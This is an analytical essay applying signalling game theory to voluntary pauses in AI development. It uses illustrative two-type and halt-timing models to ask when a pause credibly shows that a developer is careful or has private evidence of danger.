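# Voluntary Pauses in AI Development as Costly Signals

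## What is a costly signal, and what could a pause signal?

A costly signal is an observable action that gives evidence of a hidden quality, because anyone without that quality would lose too much by taking it. Economists developed the idea to explain why job applicants pay for education, and biologists to explain why deer grow antlers that hinder them. Similarly, a company that builds artificial intelligence gives up money and time when it voluntarily stops training, using or releasing a system, and outsiders may take the stop as evidence of what the company knows or how much it cares about harm. For instance, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that in November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, postponed the first stage of training its next model until at least January.

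A pause, in this sense, is a stop that the developer chooses and can reverse. A stop that it does not or cannot reverse is an abandonment. A stop ordered from outside is neither. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes how the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its June 2026 release. Outsiders could learn little about Anthropic from the restriction itself, since a reckless company would presumably have had to obey it too.

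### The signalling game

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) described an employer who cannot tell how productive an applicant is until some time after hiring, although the applicant knows. The employer can see the applicant's education, which takes money, time and effort to acquire, and offers a wage based on it. In Spence's example, education does not affect productivity, but it can still sort applicants, provided it is more costly for the less productive ones to acquire. Without that difference, all applicants would face the same wages and costs and get the same amount of schooling, so the employer would learn nothing from it.

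Game theorists later restated the story with two players. In the version that Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, set out, a sender knows a private fact about itself, its type, while a receiver knows only how probable each type is. The sender takes an action. The receiver sees it, revises those probabilities and responds, and both players' payoffs depend on the type, the action and the response. There seems to be no published model of an AI developer deciding whether to pause, but the pieces carry over easily enough. The sender is the developer. Its type might be careful, meaning that it gives weight to harm its system may do to others, or careless, meaning that it counts only its private gains and losses. The receiver might be a regulator deciding how closely to supervise the firm. On seeing a pause, the regulator applies Bayes' rule:

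$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{pause}) = \frac{P(\text{pause} \mid \text{careful})\,P(\text{careful})}{P(\text{pause} \mid \text{careful})\,P(\text{careful}) + P(\text{pause} \mid \text{careless})\,P(\text{careless})}$$

If careless developers pause as often as careful ones, the right-hand side reduces to P(careful), the regulator's prior belief. Developers choose whether to pause partly by guessing what the regulator will conclude, so one has to solve for their behaviour and the regulator's beliefs together.

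The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3*, defines by three conditions. Every type of sender takes the action that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond. After an action that some type takes, the receiver updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses its best response. After an action that no type takes, Bayes' rule does not apply because its denominator is zero, so the receiver may hold any belief, but its response must be best for that belief. If a developer pauses in equilibrium, the pause is worth its cost given what observers will conclude, and observers conclude what developers' actual behaviour warrants.

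Such an equilibrium can take several forms:

- In a separating equilibrium different types act differently: careful developers pause, careless ones carry on, and a pause identifies its author.
- In a pooling equilibrium all types act alike: every developer pauses, or none does, and the regulator is no wiser.
- In partial pooling some types mix between actions: careful developers always pause and careless ones sometimes do, so a pause raises the regulator's confidence without settling the matter.

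A careless developer mimics a careful one if it pauses in order to look careful. Whether this is worthwhile depends on a condition called single-crossing. Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, defines it as follows. If one type is willing to send a larger signal in return for a better response, then every higher type strictly prefers to. The name comes from plotting the combinations of signal and response that each type likes equally well, because the curves of two types cross at most once. For a developer that pauses, the condition is that each extra week is a smaller net loss for a careful firm than for a careless one. One reason to expect this is that, although both firms lose a week of revenue and progress, the careful firm also counts any harm to others that the week may prevent as a benefit. Sobel shows that single-crossing and some regularity conditions guarantee that a separating equilibrium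 exists, in which different types send different signals. How long a pause would have to last to separate careful firms from careless ones depends on the sizes of these losses.

But single-crossing is an assumption, and Kreps and Sobel point to settings, such as litigation, where it is not a natural one. AI could be another. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first. A developer that shares this view and cares a great deal about harm would believe that each week it pauses alone lets more dangerous developers catch up. Because it cares about others, pausing would then be a greater sacrifice for it, possibly greater than for a careless firm.

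### Beliefs about pauses that never happen

Suppose investors would take any pause as proof that a project had failed. Developers expect this, so none pauses, and investors never see the pause that might have proved them wrong. Spence noticed the same thing in the job market, where an employer can hold any opinion about levels of education that nobody chooses, because there are no data to contradict it. Kreps and Sobel describe a receiver who "threatens with beliefs" by assuming the worst about anyone who does something unexpected, which is enough to keep everyone from doing it.

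Observers' pessimism about any developer that doesn't pause can also keep a universal pause in place. Suppose every developer in an industry waits a month before each release because skipping the wait would look reckless. Each firm has good reason to keep waiting, but nobody learns anything from the wait, just as employers learn nothing from a diploma that every applicant holds.

So the same game can have many equilibria, depending on what observers would believe if they saw an action that nobody takes in equilibrium. Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, proposed restrictions on those beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion. For any such action, it rules out every type that would do worse by taking the action than by keeping to the equilibrium, however favourably the receiver responded. The receiver must then believe the sender is one of the remaining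 types. If one of those types would now be sure to gain from the action, the equilibrium fails the test.

The same reasoning applies to an industry where nobody pauses. If a firm paused for so long that a careless developer would lose by doing the same, even if everyone then believed it was careful, observers should conclude that the firm is not careless. If a careful developer would rather make that long pause and be recognized as careful than go on as before, it will pause, and the equilibrium in which nobody pauses breaks down. Wolitzky shows that in Spence's game with only two types of sender, the only outcome that survives is the one where the better type sends the smallest signal that the worse type would not copy. This rules out both pooling and pauses that are longer than necessary.

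The argument for this result fails when there are three or more types, because a middling type that deviates cannot count on observers taking it for the best. Theorists then use a stricter test, D1, under which observers also rule out a type if any response that would tempt it to deviate would tempt some other type more. Kreps and Sobel raise a different worry, that in the outcome that survives, good types must send the full signal needed to stand out even if bad types make up only one per cent of the population. Careful developers would then have to pause for as long in an industry where almost everyone is careful as in one where most are careless, which is hard to believe.

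Another objection concerns the intuitive criterion, which treats a deviating sender as if it had made a speech arguing that only a careful firm would do this. Critics say the model should include such speeches, an objection Wolitzky calls the Stiglitz critique. AI developers do make them, as Amodei did when he explained Anthropic's delay in an essay of more than 4,000 words. But Sobel shows that when talk is free and every type of sender wants the same response from the receiver, talk conveys nothing. Presumably every developer wants regulators to think it careful, so an essay can add information only through the penalty for claims found to be false or through facts that others can check.

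Spence's setting also differs from the AI industry in who sends and who reads the signals. His job applicants are numerous and enter the market too rarely to have reputations to protect, while his employers hire repeatedly and correct their mistakes. Frontier AI developers are few and release models every few months, so they do have reputations to protect, and observers have only a handful of cases to learn from about what a pause usually means.

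### What a developer can pause, and who is watching

Developers can pause at several points, including training, internal deployment and release. Anthropic delayed a training run. It also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026.

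What a developer gives up depends on what it pauses. If it holds back a release, it loses sales but can still use the model in-house and train its successor. If it postpones a training run, it loses time against rivals. If it stops internal use, it loses whatever speed the model would have added to its own work, and this pause is probably the hardest of the three for an outsider to verify. Customers notice when a product does not appear, but they learn of a postponed training run mainly because the company announces it, while employees can see it for themselves.

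Wolitzky describes a line of research in which the receiver must make an effort to observe the signal. Universal pausing would then be unstable. If observers were certain that every developer had paused, none would bother to check, and a careless developer would quietly resume development.

Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts AI workers, competitors, consumers and regulators among the receivers of developers' signals, and asks how one public act might mean different things to each. Investors are now receivers too, since Anthropic's shares began trading eleven days before it announced its delay. A developer would like light supervision from a government, a matching pause from a rival, loyalty from staff, trust from customers and patience from shareholders. It has to seek all of these with the same pause, and a delay that persuades worried researchers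 to stay could lead shareholders to sell.

A developer can signal without meaning to. Spence's applicants need not think of enrolling as a signal, and Rosenstock similarly notes that companies cannot choose which of their visible actions others will interpret. A firm that pauses only to repair its security still gives evidence about itself, but the evidence can be weaker because the repairs are valuable in themselves. Spence observed that if education is too productive relative to its cost, everyone invests heavily in it and it may cease to be a signal. According to UNN, Anthropic's delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. If such repairs are worth the lost weeks, a careless firm also has reason to pause for them.

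CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals differently, as statements or actions that would harm the sender if it backed down or failed to follow through. A public promise to pause fits that definition as what CSET calls tying hands. A pause already under way is closer to Spence's idea, because the developer bears the cost whether or not it has promised anything. In CSET's terms, that cost resembles an installment cost, which the sender incurs over time, and is partly reducible if the security work later benefits the developer.

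### Concern for harm, evidence of danger, and the state of the project

A pause shows only that the developer expected to gain more from pausing than it would lose. Observers have to infer why, and at least three private facts could explain it. The developer may care about harm to others. It may be informed, meaning that it has private evidence about whether its project is dangerous, while an uninformed developer has only the general estimate that everyone shares. Or it may lose little by pausing, because its research has stalled or it has a long lead.

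The sensible response to a pause depends on the reason for it. If the pause shows that the firm is unusually concerned about harm, a regulator can trust that firm somewhat more, but has learned nothing about anyone else's systems. If the firm paused because of something it found, the regulator should worry about every company building similar systems. If the firm's development has stalled, neither response is justified, although rivals and investors would want to know about it.

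In practice, one of the three can be present without the others. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic delayed because it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that there had been no safety or security incident behind the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. That is a claim of concern without new evidence of danger. In April 2026, by contrast, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's cyberattack abilities and published a 244-page system card (a report on a model's capabilities and risks), according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. The evidence of danger was plain in that case, but concern for others is harder to infer, since a careless firm might also withhold a model that could expose it to lawsuits.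 A careless firm with no evidence of danger could also pause when it was making little progress and say it did so for safety.

A developer can show some of this with documents. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove by playing that she has reached at least a certain level, but cannot prove that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. Similarly, a developer can publish tests that show its model is dangerous, or demonstrate that its project has reached at least a certain stage, but it will struggle to prove that it has found nothing alarming or has nothing better in reserve. No test result can show that a developer is concerned, so observers have to judge its concern by what it is willing to give up.

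A sender's willingness to bear the cost of a signal is an imperfect guide to the quality that the receiver values. Spence noted in a footnote that a signal's cost may be correlated with one ability and not another, and *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) studies equilibria in which the sender's cost is only loosely correlated with that quality. Observers of a pause face this problem because the cost of pausing depends on the state of the project as well as on the developer's concern. This makes the intuitive criterion much less useful. A very long pause may rule out a careless firm with a thriving project, but not a careless firm with a stalled one, which loses almost nothing by pausing. When Kreps and Sobel surveyed the field in 1994, they found little work on cases like this, in which senders' types vary in several respects at once.

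The stage at which a developer pauses also gives some evidence of its reasons. A developer that holds back a finished model has had the chance to test it, so a dangerous result is a plausible reason. If a developer postpones a training run, the decision cannot be based on tests of that model. The developer may be concerned about harm, may have been alarmed by an earlier model, or may have nothing ready to train.

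## When does the length of a pause separate careful developers from careless ones?

A pause can separate careful developers from careless ones if it is too long for a careless developer to copy but short enough for a careful one to accept. Whether any length meets both conditions depends mainly on how much each type loses from each week of pausing. The model that follows is an illustration, and its numbers are not estimates for any real company.

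### A model with two types

Suppose observers start out thinking that a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. The developer chooses to pause for t weeks and cannot change its mind afterwards. If observers then believe with probability μ that it is careful, their trust is worth 20μ to it. A firm that everyone is sure is careful therefore gains 20, and a firm that everyone is sure is careless gains nothing. Each week costs a careful developer 2 and a careless one 5. For example, both might lose 5 a week in revenue and progress, while the careful firm also counts 3 a week of prevented harm as a benefit. Their payoffs are then

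$$U_{\text{careful}} = 20\mu - 2t, \qquad U_{\text{careless}} = 20\mu - 5t$$

In a separating equilibrium, the careless developer does not pause and gets a payoff of 0, because a pause that doesn't make it look careful would only cost it money. Copying a careful developer's pause of t weeks would earn it 20 − 5t, which is no better than 0 once t reaches 4. The careful developer gets 20 − 2t from pausing and 0 from carrying on, so it will accept a pause of up to 10 weeks. Any length from 4 to 10 weeks can therefore separate the two, as long as observers take anything shorter as a sign of carelessness. A four-week pause costs the careful developer least, leaving it with 20 − 8 = 12.

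If observers insisted on eight weeks, the careful developer's payoff would be only 4. The intuitive criterion rules out this requirement. A careless firm could never gain from pausing for slightly more than four weeks, however much observers trusted it afterwards. Observers should therefore conclude that a firm that pauses this long is careful, and the careful firm doesn't need to pause any longer.

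A pause of less than four weeks can still be some evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose that all careful developers pause for three weeks and a third of careless ones copy them. Observers who see a three-week pause will be 75% sure that the developer is careful. A careless developer then gains 15 from copying and loses 15 from the pause, so it does equally well either way. But this partial pooling also fails the intuitive criterion, because the careful developer gets only 15 − 6 = 9 and would do better by pausing for a little over four weeks.

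If nobody pauses, observers still see a 50% chance that any given developer is careful, and each developer gets 10. A careless developer that paused for t weeks and won complete trust would get 20 − 5t, which beats 10 only if t is less than 2. A careful developer would get 20 − 2t, which beats 10 whenever t is less than 5. Only a careful developer could therefore gain from a pause of between two and five weeks. Observers who reason this way must trust a firm that pauses for three weeks, so careful developers will do it, and the equilibrium in which nobody pauses breaks down. But once careful firms pause, observers know that any firm that doesn't is careless, and it gets 0 instead of 10. Careless firms then have more reason to copy the pause, so careful firms have to extend it to four weeks to remain distinguishable.

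The same thing happens at any prior belief p below 1, for pauses between 4(1 − p) and 10(1 − p) weeks. If observers are already 99% sure that a developer is careful, a pause of about 7 to 17 hours is enough to break the equilibrium in which nobody pauses. In the separating equilibrium that replaces it, careful developers still pause for four weeks.

Careful developers can be worse off in the separating equilibrium than if nobody could signal. They get 12 in the equilibrium, but without signaling every developer would get 20p, which is more than 12 whenever p is above 60%. If the prior p is 90%, every developer would get 18 without signaling, while in the equilibrium careful developers get 12 and careless ones get 0. A careful firm can't avoid this loss by skipping the pause on its own, because it would then look careless. The equilibrium benefits regulators, who learn which firms to watch,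 and anyone the pause itself protects.

The separating range depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that trust is worth the same to both types of developer, though light supervision could well be worth more to a firm that means to cut corners. If trust were worth more than 50 to the careless developer, that developer would copy even a ten-week pause, and no pause the careful developer would accept could separate them. The second assumption is that every week counts as a sacrifice. If any sensible firm would spend the first two weeks on repairs that pay for themselves, those weeks don't help separate the two types, and the range moves to between 6 and 12 weeks.

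### When pausing costs the careful developer more

Now suppose the costs are swapped, so that a week costs the careful developer 5 and the careless one 2. This could happen if the careful developer leads the industry. It might lose 8 a week in revenue and progress but value the harm prevented at 3, while the careless developer is far behind and loses only 2. The careless developer would copy any pause shorter than ten weeks, but the careful developer will accept at most four, so no length of pause separates them.

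The types cannot separate in any other way either. If only careless developers paused, pausing would expose them, and they would stop pausing. If developers paused for two different lengths of time, careless ones would always be more willing than careful ones to choose the longer pause, so it would earn no more trust than the shorter one and no developer would choose it. Every equilibrium is therefore a pooling equilibrium.

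In the swapped game, a pause can count against a firm. If, as before, nobody in the industry pauses and observers give a developer a 50% chance of being careful, a careful developer could gain only from a pause of less than two weeks, while a careless one could gain from a pause of up to five. By the intuitive criterion, observers should therefore take a three-week pause as proof of carelessness. The stricter test, D1, extends that suspicion to pauses of any length, so a careful firm that wants to look careful would be right not to pause.

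*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, by Rosenstock, describes the same difficulty informally. The paper uses "beneficence signalling" to mean all the ways in which AI developers can express that their technology and methods are good for society. Rosenstock argues that a signal which is easy to fake can still work if it is costly, provided that the cost is not too heavy for honest senders, and warns that costly signals might be incompatible with competitive success. In the two-type model, a pause must last at least four weeks to deter fakers and at most ten weeks for honest senders to bear it. With the costs swapped, the minimum is above the maximum.

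We can't tell from the paper when both conditions can hold, because Rosenstock does not give developers types and payoffs, compare what a signal costs each of them, or discuss pauses. The closest thing to a formal result is in earlier work by Rosenstock and O'Connor, who model players that repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can apologise after failing to. An apology can sustain cooperation either because it is costly or because it is hard to fake, but the same players have to meet often enough, and some must be willing to accept apologies before they have much reason to.

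In the model, a careful firm loses less by pausing than a careless one if the harm it expects to prevent each week outweighs the extra revenue and progress it gives up relative to the careless firm. Anthropic and one of its staff have given reasons to doubt that this holds for AI developers.

Under the earlier version of Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risk, finding that a model had crossed certain danger thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of the third version, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that such a finding could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, with little visible public benefit. He believed that some companies not far behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them raise money and recruit. According to Anthropic's *Responsible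 Scaling Policy* (2026), if one developer paused while others moved ahead, the companies with the fewest safeguards would set the industry's pace, and the responsible ones could no longer do safety research. A careless firm would not mind losing the ability to do that research, so this loss discourages only careful firms from pausing.

These arguments come from a company with an interest in not pausing, and a careless company could make the same arguments. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic objected that Anthropic should not treat the political climate as fixed, since frontier developers could help change it by telling the public that a pause is possible and desirable. How much a developer loses by pausing would then depend partly on what developers had been telling the public.

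A more important limitation is that the arguments concern long pauses. Karnofsky had in mind security standards that he thought Anthropic could meet only by stopping development, potentially for years, or by doing something nearly as drastic. A pause of a few weeks would give rivals much less time to catch up.

Which developer finds an extra week more costly may therefore change as a pause goes on. Suppose each week costs the careful developer 2 for the first six weeks and 8 after that, because rivals begin to overtake it, while the careless developer's weekly cost stays at 5. If trust is worth 20, a four-week pause still separates them. If trust is worth 100, the careless developer will copy any pause shorter than 20 weeks, but a 20-week pause would cost the careful developer 124, more than the trust is worth. Short pauses could show care when little trust is at stake, but fail to do so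 when a government is deciding whether to let a company supervise itself.

Karnofsky also argued for the other side, writing that a unilateral pause could be a credible signal of seriousness and that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. This holds in the model if observers can see who is leading. They would then be comparing a careful leader, which loses 5 for each week it pauses, with a careless leader, which loses the full 8. The careless leader would copy a pause of up to two and a half weeks and the careful one would accept up to four, so a pause of about three weeks would separate them. The reversal is therefore a problem when observers cannot tell a leading firm from a trailing one, for instance because companies keep their best models in-house. Even so, Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026 a company that paused alone to raise the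 alarm would look deluded. If he was right, such a company would have gained little trust by pausing.

A pause probably hurts a careful developer less than a careless one when it lasts a few weeks and outsiders know roughly how the firm compares with its rivals. If the pause lasts many months, or progress is secret, it is at least as likely to hurt the careful developer more.

### Why stay paused once observers trust the developer?

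So far we have assumed that the developer fixes the length of its pause in advance. In practice, it can usually resume whenever it likes. Anthropic (2026) explained in its policy's update log that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but did not mention a minimum length.

If only careful developers begin the four-week pause, observers know by the end of the first day that the developer is careful. The remaining weeks would cost it money and earn it no more trust, so it resumes development. But a careless developer can also afford one day, which costs it about 0.7 and would earn it 20, so it copies the pause. Pausing for a day then no longer shows that a developer is careful. The same problem arises with education. If only able students enrol at university, employers should hire them on the day they enrol, but then everyone will enrol.

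Economists have known about this problem since the 1980s, and many concluded that signalling could not work without commitment unless observers held rather strange beliefs. Starkov (2022) showed in *Only Time Will Tell* that some signalling is still possible without commitment. In his model, a sender of fixed type acts repeatedly at very short intervals and always prefers a better reputation. Observers respond only to what they currently believe. He also assumes that they are "never dissuaded once convinced", meaning that they never reconsider a type they have ruled out.

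Starkov proves that with two types, the better type never takes an action that reveals it for certain. If it did, the worse type could take the same action once, win complete trust and then do as it liked. The worse type can reveal itself, however. In any equilibrium where actions convey information through their costs, both types take the same costly action, but the worse type stops at random, a pattern Starkov calls attrition. For developers, this would mean that careful and careless firms all pause, careless ones resume one by one, and observers grow more confident in the firms still paused without ever becoming certain.

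The random dropping out works only if a careless firm is indifferent between pausing for another week and resuming. Suppose, for example, that a firm gets 10μ from trust for each week it stays paused. A firm that resumes shows that it is careless and gets nothing from then on. Each week of pausing costs a careful firm 2, as before. A careless firm's weekly cost starts at 5 and rises as the firm falls further behind, until it levels off at 9. The example follows the pattern of Starkov's equilibrium, but the numbers are not his.

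| Week | Cost to a careless firm | Belief that a paused firm is careful | Share of careless firms still paused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 7 | 70% | 43% |
| 4 | 8 | 80% | 25% |
| 5 | 9 | 90% | 11% |

Each week, the benefit a careless firm gets from being trusted exactly equals what it loses by staying paused. Careful firms lose less, so they strictly prefer to stay paused. After the fifth week, the weekly loss stops rising, no more firms drop out, and observers remain 90% sure that the firms still paused are careful.

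In this example, a firm that resumes in the third week is certainly careless, but one that is still paused in the fifth week has a one in ten chance of being careless too. Outside the model, a firm might also resume early because it has finished its repairs or found that its system is safe, so an early return would be weaker evidence of carelessness. If the developer never said how long it would pause, observers may also disagree about what counts as early.

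The example also leaves out any date on which all the firms resume with their reputations intact. If one were approaching, careless firms would have a reason to hold out for it, and fewer would drop out beforehand unless the last weeks were especially expensive. Since a pause can by definition end, we can probably learn less from which firms drop out of one than from which firms abandon a habit they are supposed to keep up indefinitely.

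Starkov's main example of such a habit is Apple's App Store commission. In an antitrust case, Apple cited the fact that it had never raised the commission as evidence that it faced competition. But a monopolist might also keep its prices low to make regulators think it has competitors. Starkov concludes that a single price cut proves little and that persistently low prices suggest competition, but that prices alone can never rule out market power.

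The result is even weaker with more than two types. If a version of single-crossing holds for whole strategies, not just single actions, only the lowest type ever separates from the rest through costly actions. For example, if developers could be careless, middling or careful, a long pause might gradually persuade observers that a firm was not careless, but it would never help them tell a careful firm from a middling one. This depends on the number of types being finite. If concern for harm varies continuously, the least concerned firms can end their pauses first, then the next least concerned, and observers may eventually learn a great deal.

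Starkov describes what informative equilibria would look like, but they don't always exist. He reports that Swinkels found that everyone pools in the education setting. A pause seems closer to Apple's prices than to education, because a developer can enjoy the trust of regulators and staff while it is still paused, whereas a student has to leave education to collect her wage.

Starkov's assumption about beliefs is also open to question. As he acknowledges, Kaya and Roddie found that types can separate fully and at once if observers are willing to withdraw their trust. In the two-type model, a careful developer one week into a four-week pause would then finish it, because skipping the remaining three weeks would save it 6 but lose it trust worth 20. Starkov considers the threat to withdraw trust reasonable mainly when a sender's type can change over time. An AI company's priorities can change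 with its leadership, investors or finances, so observers would have good reason to keep watching a developer they already trust, and a careful developer would have a reason to stay paused.

Observers may also be unable to see clearly whether a developer has stopped, especially if it has suspended only training or internal use. Heinsalu (2017), in *Good signals gone bad*, studied senders who exert effort over time while others see only a noisy public signal of it. In some equilibria, the sender with the higher cost of effort exerts strictly more of it, because the low-cost sender can make up later for a lazy start, while the high-cost sender would not find that worthwhile. If pausing is less costly for careful developers, they might carry on at first and pause later, while careless ones pause at once to make an impression. The meaning of the signal can also switch over time, depending on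 which type observers expect to send it, so observers would have to consider when a pause began as well as how long it lasted.

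## What does the date of a halt reveal, and how often do uninformed developers copy it?

A developer may pause because it has found evidence of danger, in which case the date of the pause is a clue to what it knows. To separate the effect of evidence from that of concern for others, suppose that all developers care equally about harm and differ only in whether they are informed, meaning that they run tests that can reveal a danger. Outsiders can't tell the two types apart, and both want to be seen as informed, since regulators and customers presumably have more confidence in a firm that would notice a danger. An uninformed developer might therefore halt without any evidence, to look as if it had some.

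### How often do uninformed developers copy a halt?

Suppose half of developers are informed. An informed developer gets an alarm with probability 0.3 and then prefers to halt, whatever outsiders think. An uninformed developer loses K by halting. Any developer gains R times the probability that outsiders assign to its being informed. As before, the numbers are illustrative, not estimates.

Let h be the probability that an uninformed developer halts. Genuine halts then come from 15% of all developers (half of 30%), and copied ones from half of h. By Bayes' rule, outsiders believe

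$$P(\text{informed} \mid \text{halt}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + h}, \qquad P(\text{informed} \mid \text{no halt}) = \frac{0.7}{1.7 - h}$$

An uninformed developer is willing to copy if the difference in reputation is worth at least the cost of halting:

$$R\left(\frac{0.3}{0.3 + h} - \frac{0.7}{1.7 - h}\right) \geq K$$

If no uninformed developers copy the halt, h is zero, so outsiders can be certain that a developer that halts is informed, while they give one that carries on a 41% chance of being informed. The first uninformed developer to copy would gain the difference, 0.59R. If K is at least 0.59R, nobody copies. If K is lower, some uninformed developers copy, and each additional copier makes a halt weaker evidence that a developer is informed. Copying increases until an uninformed developer does equally well by halting or carrying on.

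| Cost of halting (K) | Share of uninformed developers that halt | Belief after a halt | Belief after carrying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59R or more | 0% | 100% | 41% |
| 0.50R | 3% | 92% | 42% |
| 0.25R | 13% | 70% | 45% |
| 0.10R | 22% | 57% | 47% |
| 0.01R | 29% | 51% | 50% |

At K = 0.25R, uninformed developers halt about 13% of the time, and a halt raises outsiders' belief that a developer is informed from 50% to about 70%. The belief after a halt is 25 percentage points higher than after carrying on. This gap has to equal K/R whenever some uninformed developers copy and others don't, because otherwise one choice would be better than the other. To judge how much to read into a halt, outsiders would therefore need to know roughly what it costs a developer that has found nothing.

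If uninformed developers halted 30% of the time, as often as informed ones, both beliefs would be 50% and uninformed developers would gain nothing by copying. So copying stays rarer than genuine halting as long as K is positive. As K approaches zero, copying approaches 30% and outsiders learn less and less from a halt. A developer whose project has stalled may be close to this limit.

Regulators may care more about whether a project is dangerous than about who noticed the danger. Suppose that every alarm is correct and that half of all projects are dangerous. At K = 0.25R, a halt has a 70% chance of following a real alarm. The other 30% of halts come from uninformed developers, whose projects each have a 50% chance of being dangerous. The probability that a halted project is dangerous is therefore 70% + 15% = 85%. For a project that continues, it is about 40%.

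### Who copies, and who ignores an alarm?

These results assume that an informed developer without an alarm loses more than K by halting, because its tests found nothing and it can therefore expect more from carrying on. For example, suppose a developer values carrying on at 60, minus 100 for the harm if the project is dangerous. With a 50% chance of danger, an uninformed developer expects to gain 10 by carrying on, so K is 10. If the tests detect 60% of dangers, an informed developer that gets no alarm lowers its estimate of the danger to 29% and would lose about 31 by halting. One that gets an alarm is 40 better off if it halts. If R is 40, the reputational gain from halting is worth 10, which is just enough to tempt the uninformed developer but far too little to tempt an informed one that got no alarm.

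The assumption could fail if an informed developer has a weaker business, perhaps because it spent so much on testing, and would lose less than K by halting even when it has found nothing. It would then be the first to halt for show. Outsiders could still infer from a halt that the developer was informed, but not that there had been an alarm.

Copying also depends on how likely outsiders already think it is that a developer is informed. If K is 0.25R and they put the chance at 10%, an uninformed developer halts about 7% of the time. This rises to about 13% when they put the chance between 40% and 50%, falls to 9% at 70%, and reaches zero at about 81%. A developer would gain little from copying if outsiders were already nearly sure it was informed, or if they were nearly sure it wasn't, because in the second case they would assume its halt was a copy.

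Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in a different setting in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*. In their model, an investor watches a startup's performance reports and can end the relationship, while a startup that isn't worth funding can secretly spend money to make its reports look better. Such a startup does this when its reputation is middling, and most intensely when the investor is about to withdraw, but only if it cares enough about the future. The startup is trying to avoid being cut off, whereas an AI developer copies by stopping itself, but in both cases the temptation is greatest when outsiders could be persuaded either way. A halt by a developer with a middling reputation therefore deserves more suspicion than the same halt by a trusted one.

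The assumption that an alarmed developer always halts is more doubtful. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two competing labs, each with a private early warning system, that choose whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show each other their evidence. Because they fear losing their position, the labs act only at too high a level of risk, so even compelling warnings don't get them to coordinate. Each may also suspect the other of exaggerating the risk. This is probably the closest model in the AI literature to the one here, although the reason for doubting a warning is different. A lab in that model may invent a warning to slow its rival down, while an uninformed developer in the halt model invents one to look well informed.

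Suppose fear of rivals keeps half of alarmed developers from halting. Genuine halts fall from 30% of informed developers to 15%. At K = 0.25R, copying also falls, from 13% to about 6%, so outsiders who see a halt are 72% sure that the developer is informed, almost the same as before. But a developer that carries on is less reassuring, because the probability that its project is dangerous rises from 40% to 46%. Competition may therefore weaken the evidence from developers that continue more than the evidence from those that halt.

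### Are early halts better evidence than late ones?

So far alarms have all come at once. Suppose instead that they arrive over time: half of projects are dangerous, and in each month an informed developer with a dangerous project has a 20% chance of getting an alarm if it has not had one already. About 30% of informed developers get an alarm within four months, as in the one-period example. Among those still running at the start of month n, the share that get an alarm during the month is

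$$g_n = 0.2 \times \frac{0.8^{\,n-1}}{1 + 0.8^{\,n-1}}$$

The probability that a project is dangerous, given that no alarm has come, falls from 50% at the start to 25% by the sixth month and 8% by the twelfth. It falls because developers with dangerous projects keep dropping out. The monthly rate of genuine halts therefore falls from 10% to about 5% in month 6 and 2% in month 12.

Suppose that 2% of the remaining uninformed developers halt every month. They might halt because of their budgets, or because a new chief executive wants to look responsible.

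| Month | Rate of genuine halts | Belief before a halt | Belief after a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 8% | 46% | 77% |
| 6 | 5% | 42% | 64% |
| 9 | 3% | 41% | 50% |
| 12 | 2% | 40% | 35% |

A late halt is weaker evidence here because genuine halts have become rare by then, while copied ones continue at the same rate. From month 11, uninformed developers are more likely to halt than informed ones, so halting makes a developer look less informed. Outsiders would then have to assume that a firm that stopped after a year probably had no better reason than any other firm.

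But uninformed developers that halt to improve their reputation wouldn't keep doing this, because by month 11 they would lose K by halting and also look worse. They would do better to halt earlier, when observers expect alarms, or not at all.

Suppose that outsiders settle their opinion of each developer after 12 months and that halting costs 0.25R on any date. If halts in March impressed outsiders more than halts in June, every uninformed developer planning to copy would halt in March, until the advantage disappeared. In equilibrium, a halt must therefore earn the same reputation in every month when some developers copy, so its date doesn't help outsiders judge whether the developer is informed. Copied halts become rarer at the same pace as genuine ones, with about one copy for every two genuine halts. Roughly 5% of the remaining uninformed developers halt in the first month, 2% in the sixth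 and 0.6% in the twelfth. Outsiders are 66% sure that a developer is informed if it halts at any time in the year and 41% sure if it never does.

This result depends on the cost K being the same in every month. If the project has a fixed end, a developer that halts late gives up fewer months of it. If the cost falls steadily from 0.25R in the first month to a twelfth of that in the last, the belief after a halt also falls, from about 68% in the first month to 58% in the sixth and 45% in the twelfth. Late halts are again weaker evidence, here because the developer gives up less.

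A developer could also lose more by halting closer to a launch. If it halts the week before, it may already have paid for computers, advertising and staff, and may disappoint customers who have made plans. Few firms with no evidence would accept such losses to look well informed, so a halt just before launch could be the best evidence that a developer is well informed. Outsiders should ask what the developer still had to lose when it stopped, because they can't learn that from the date alone.

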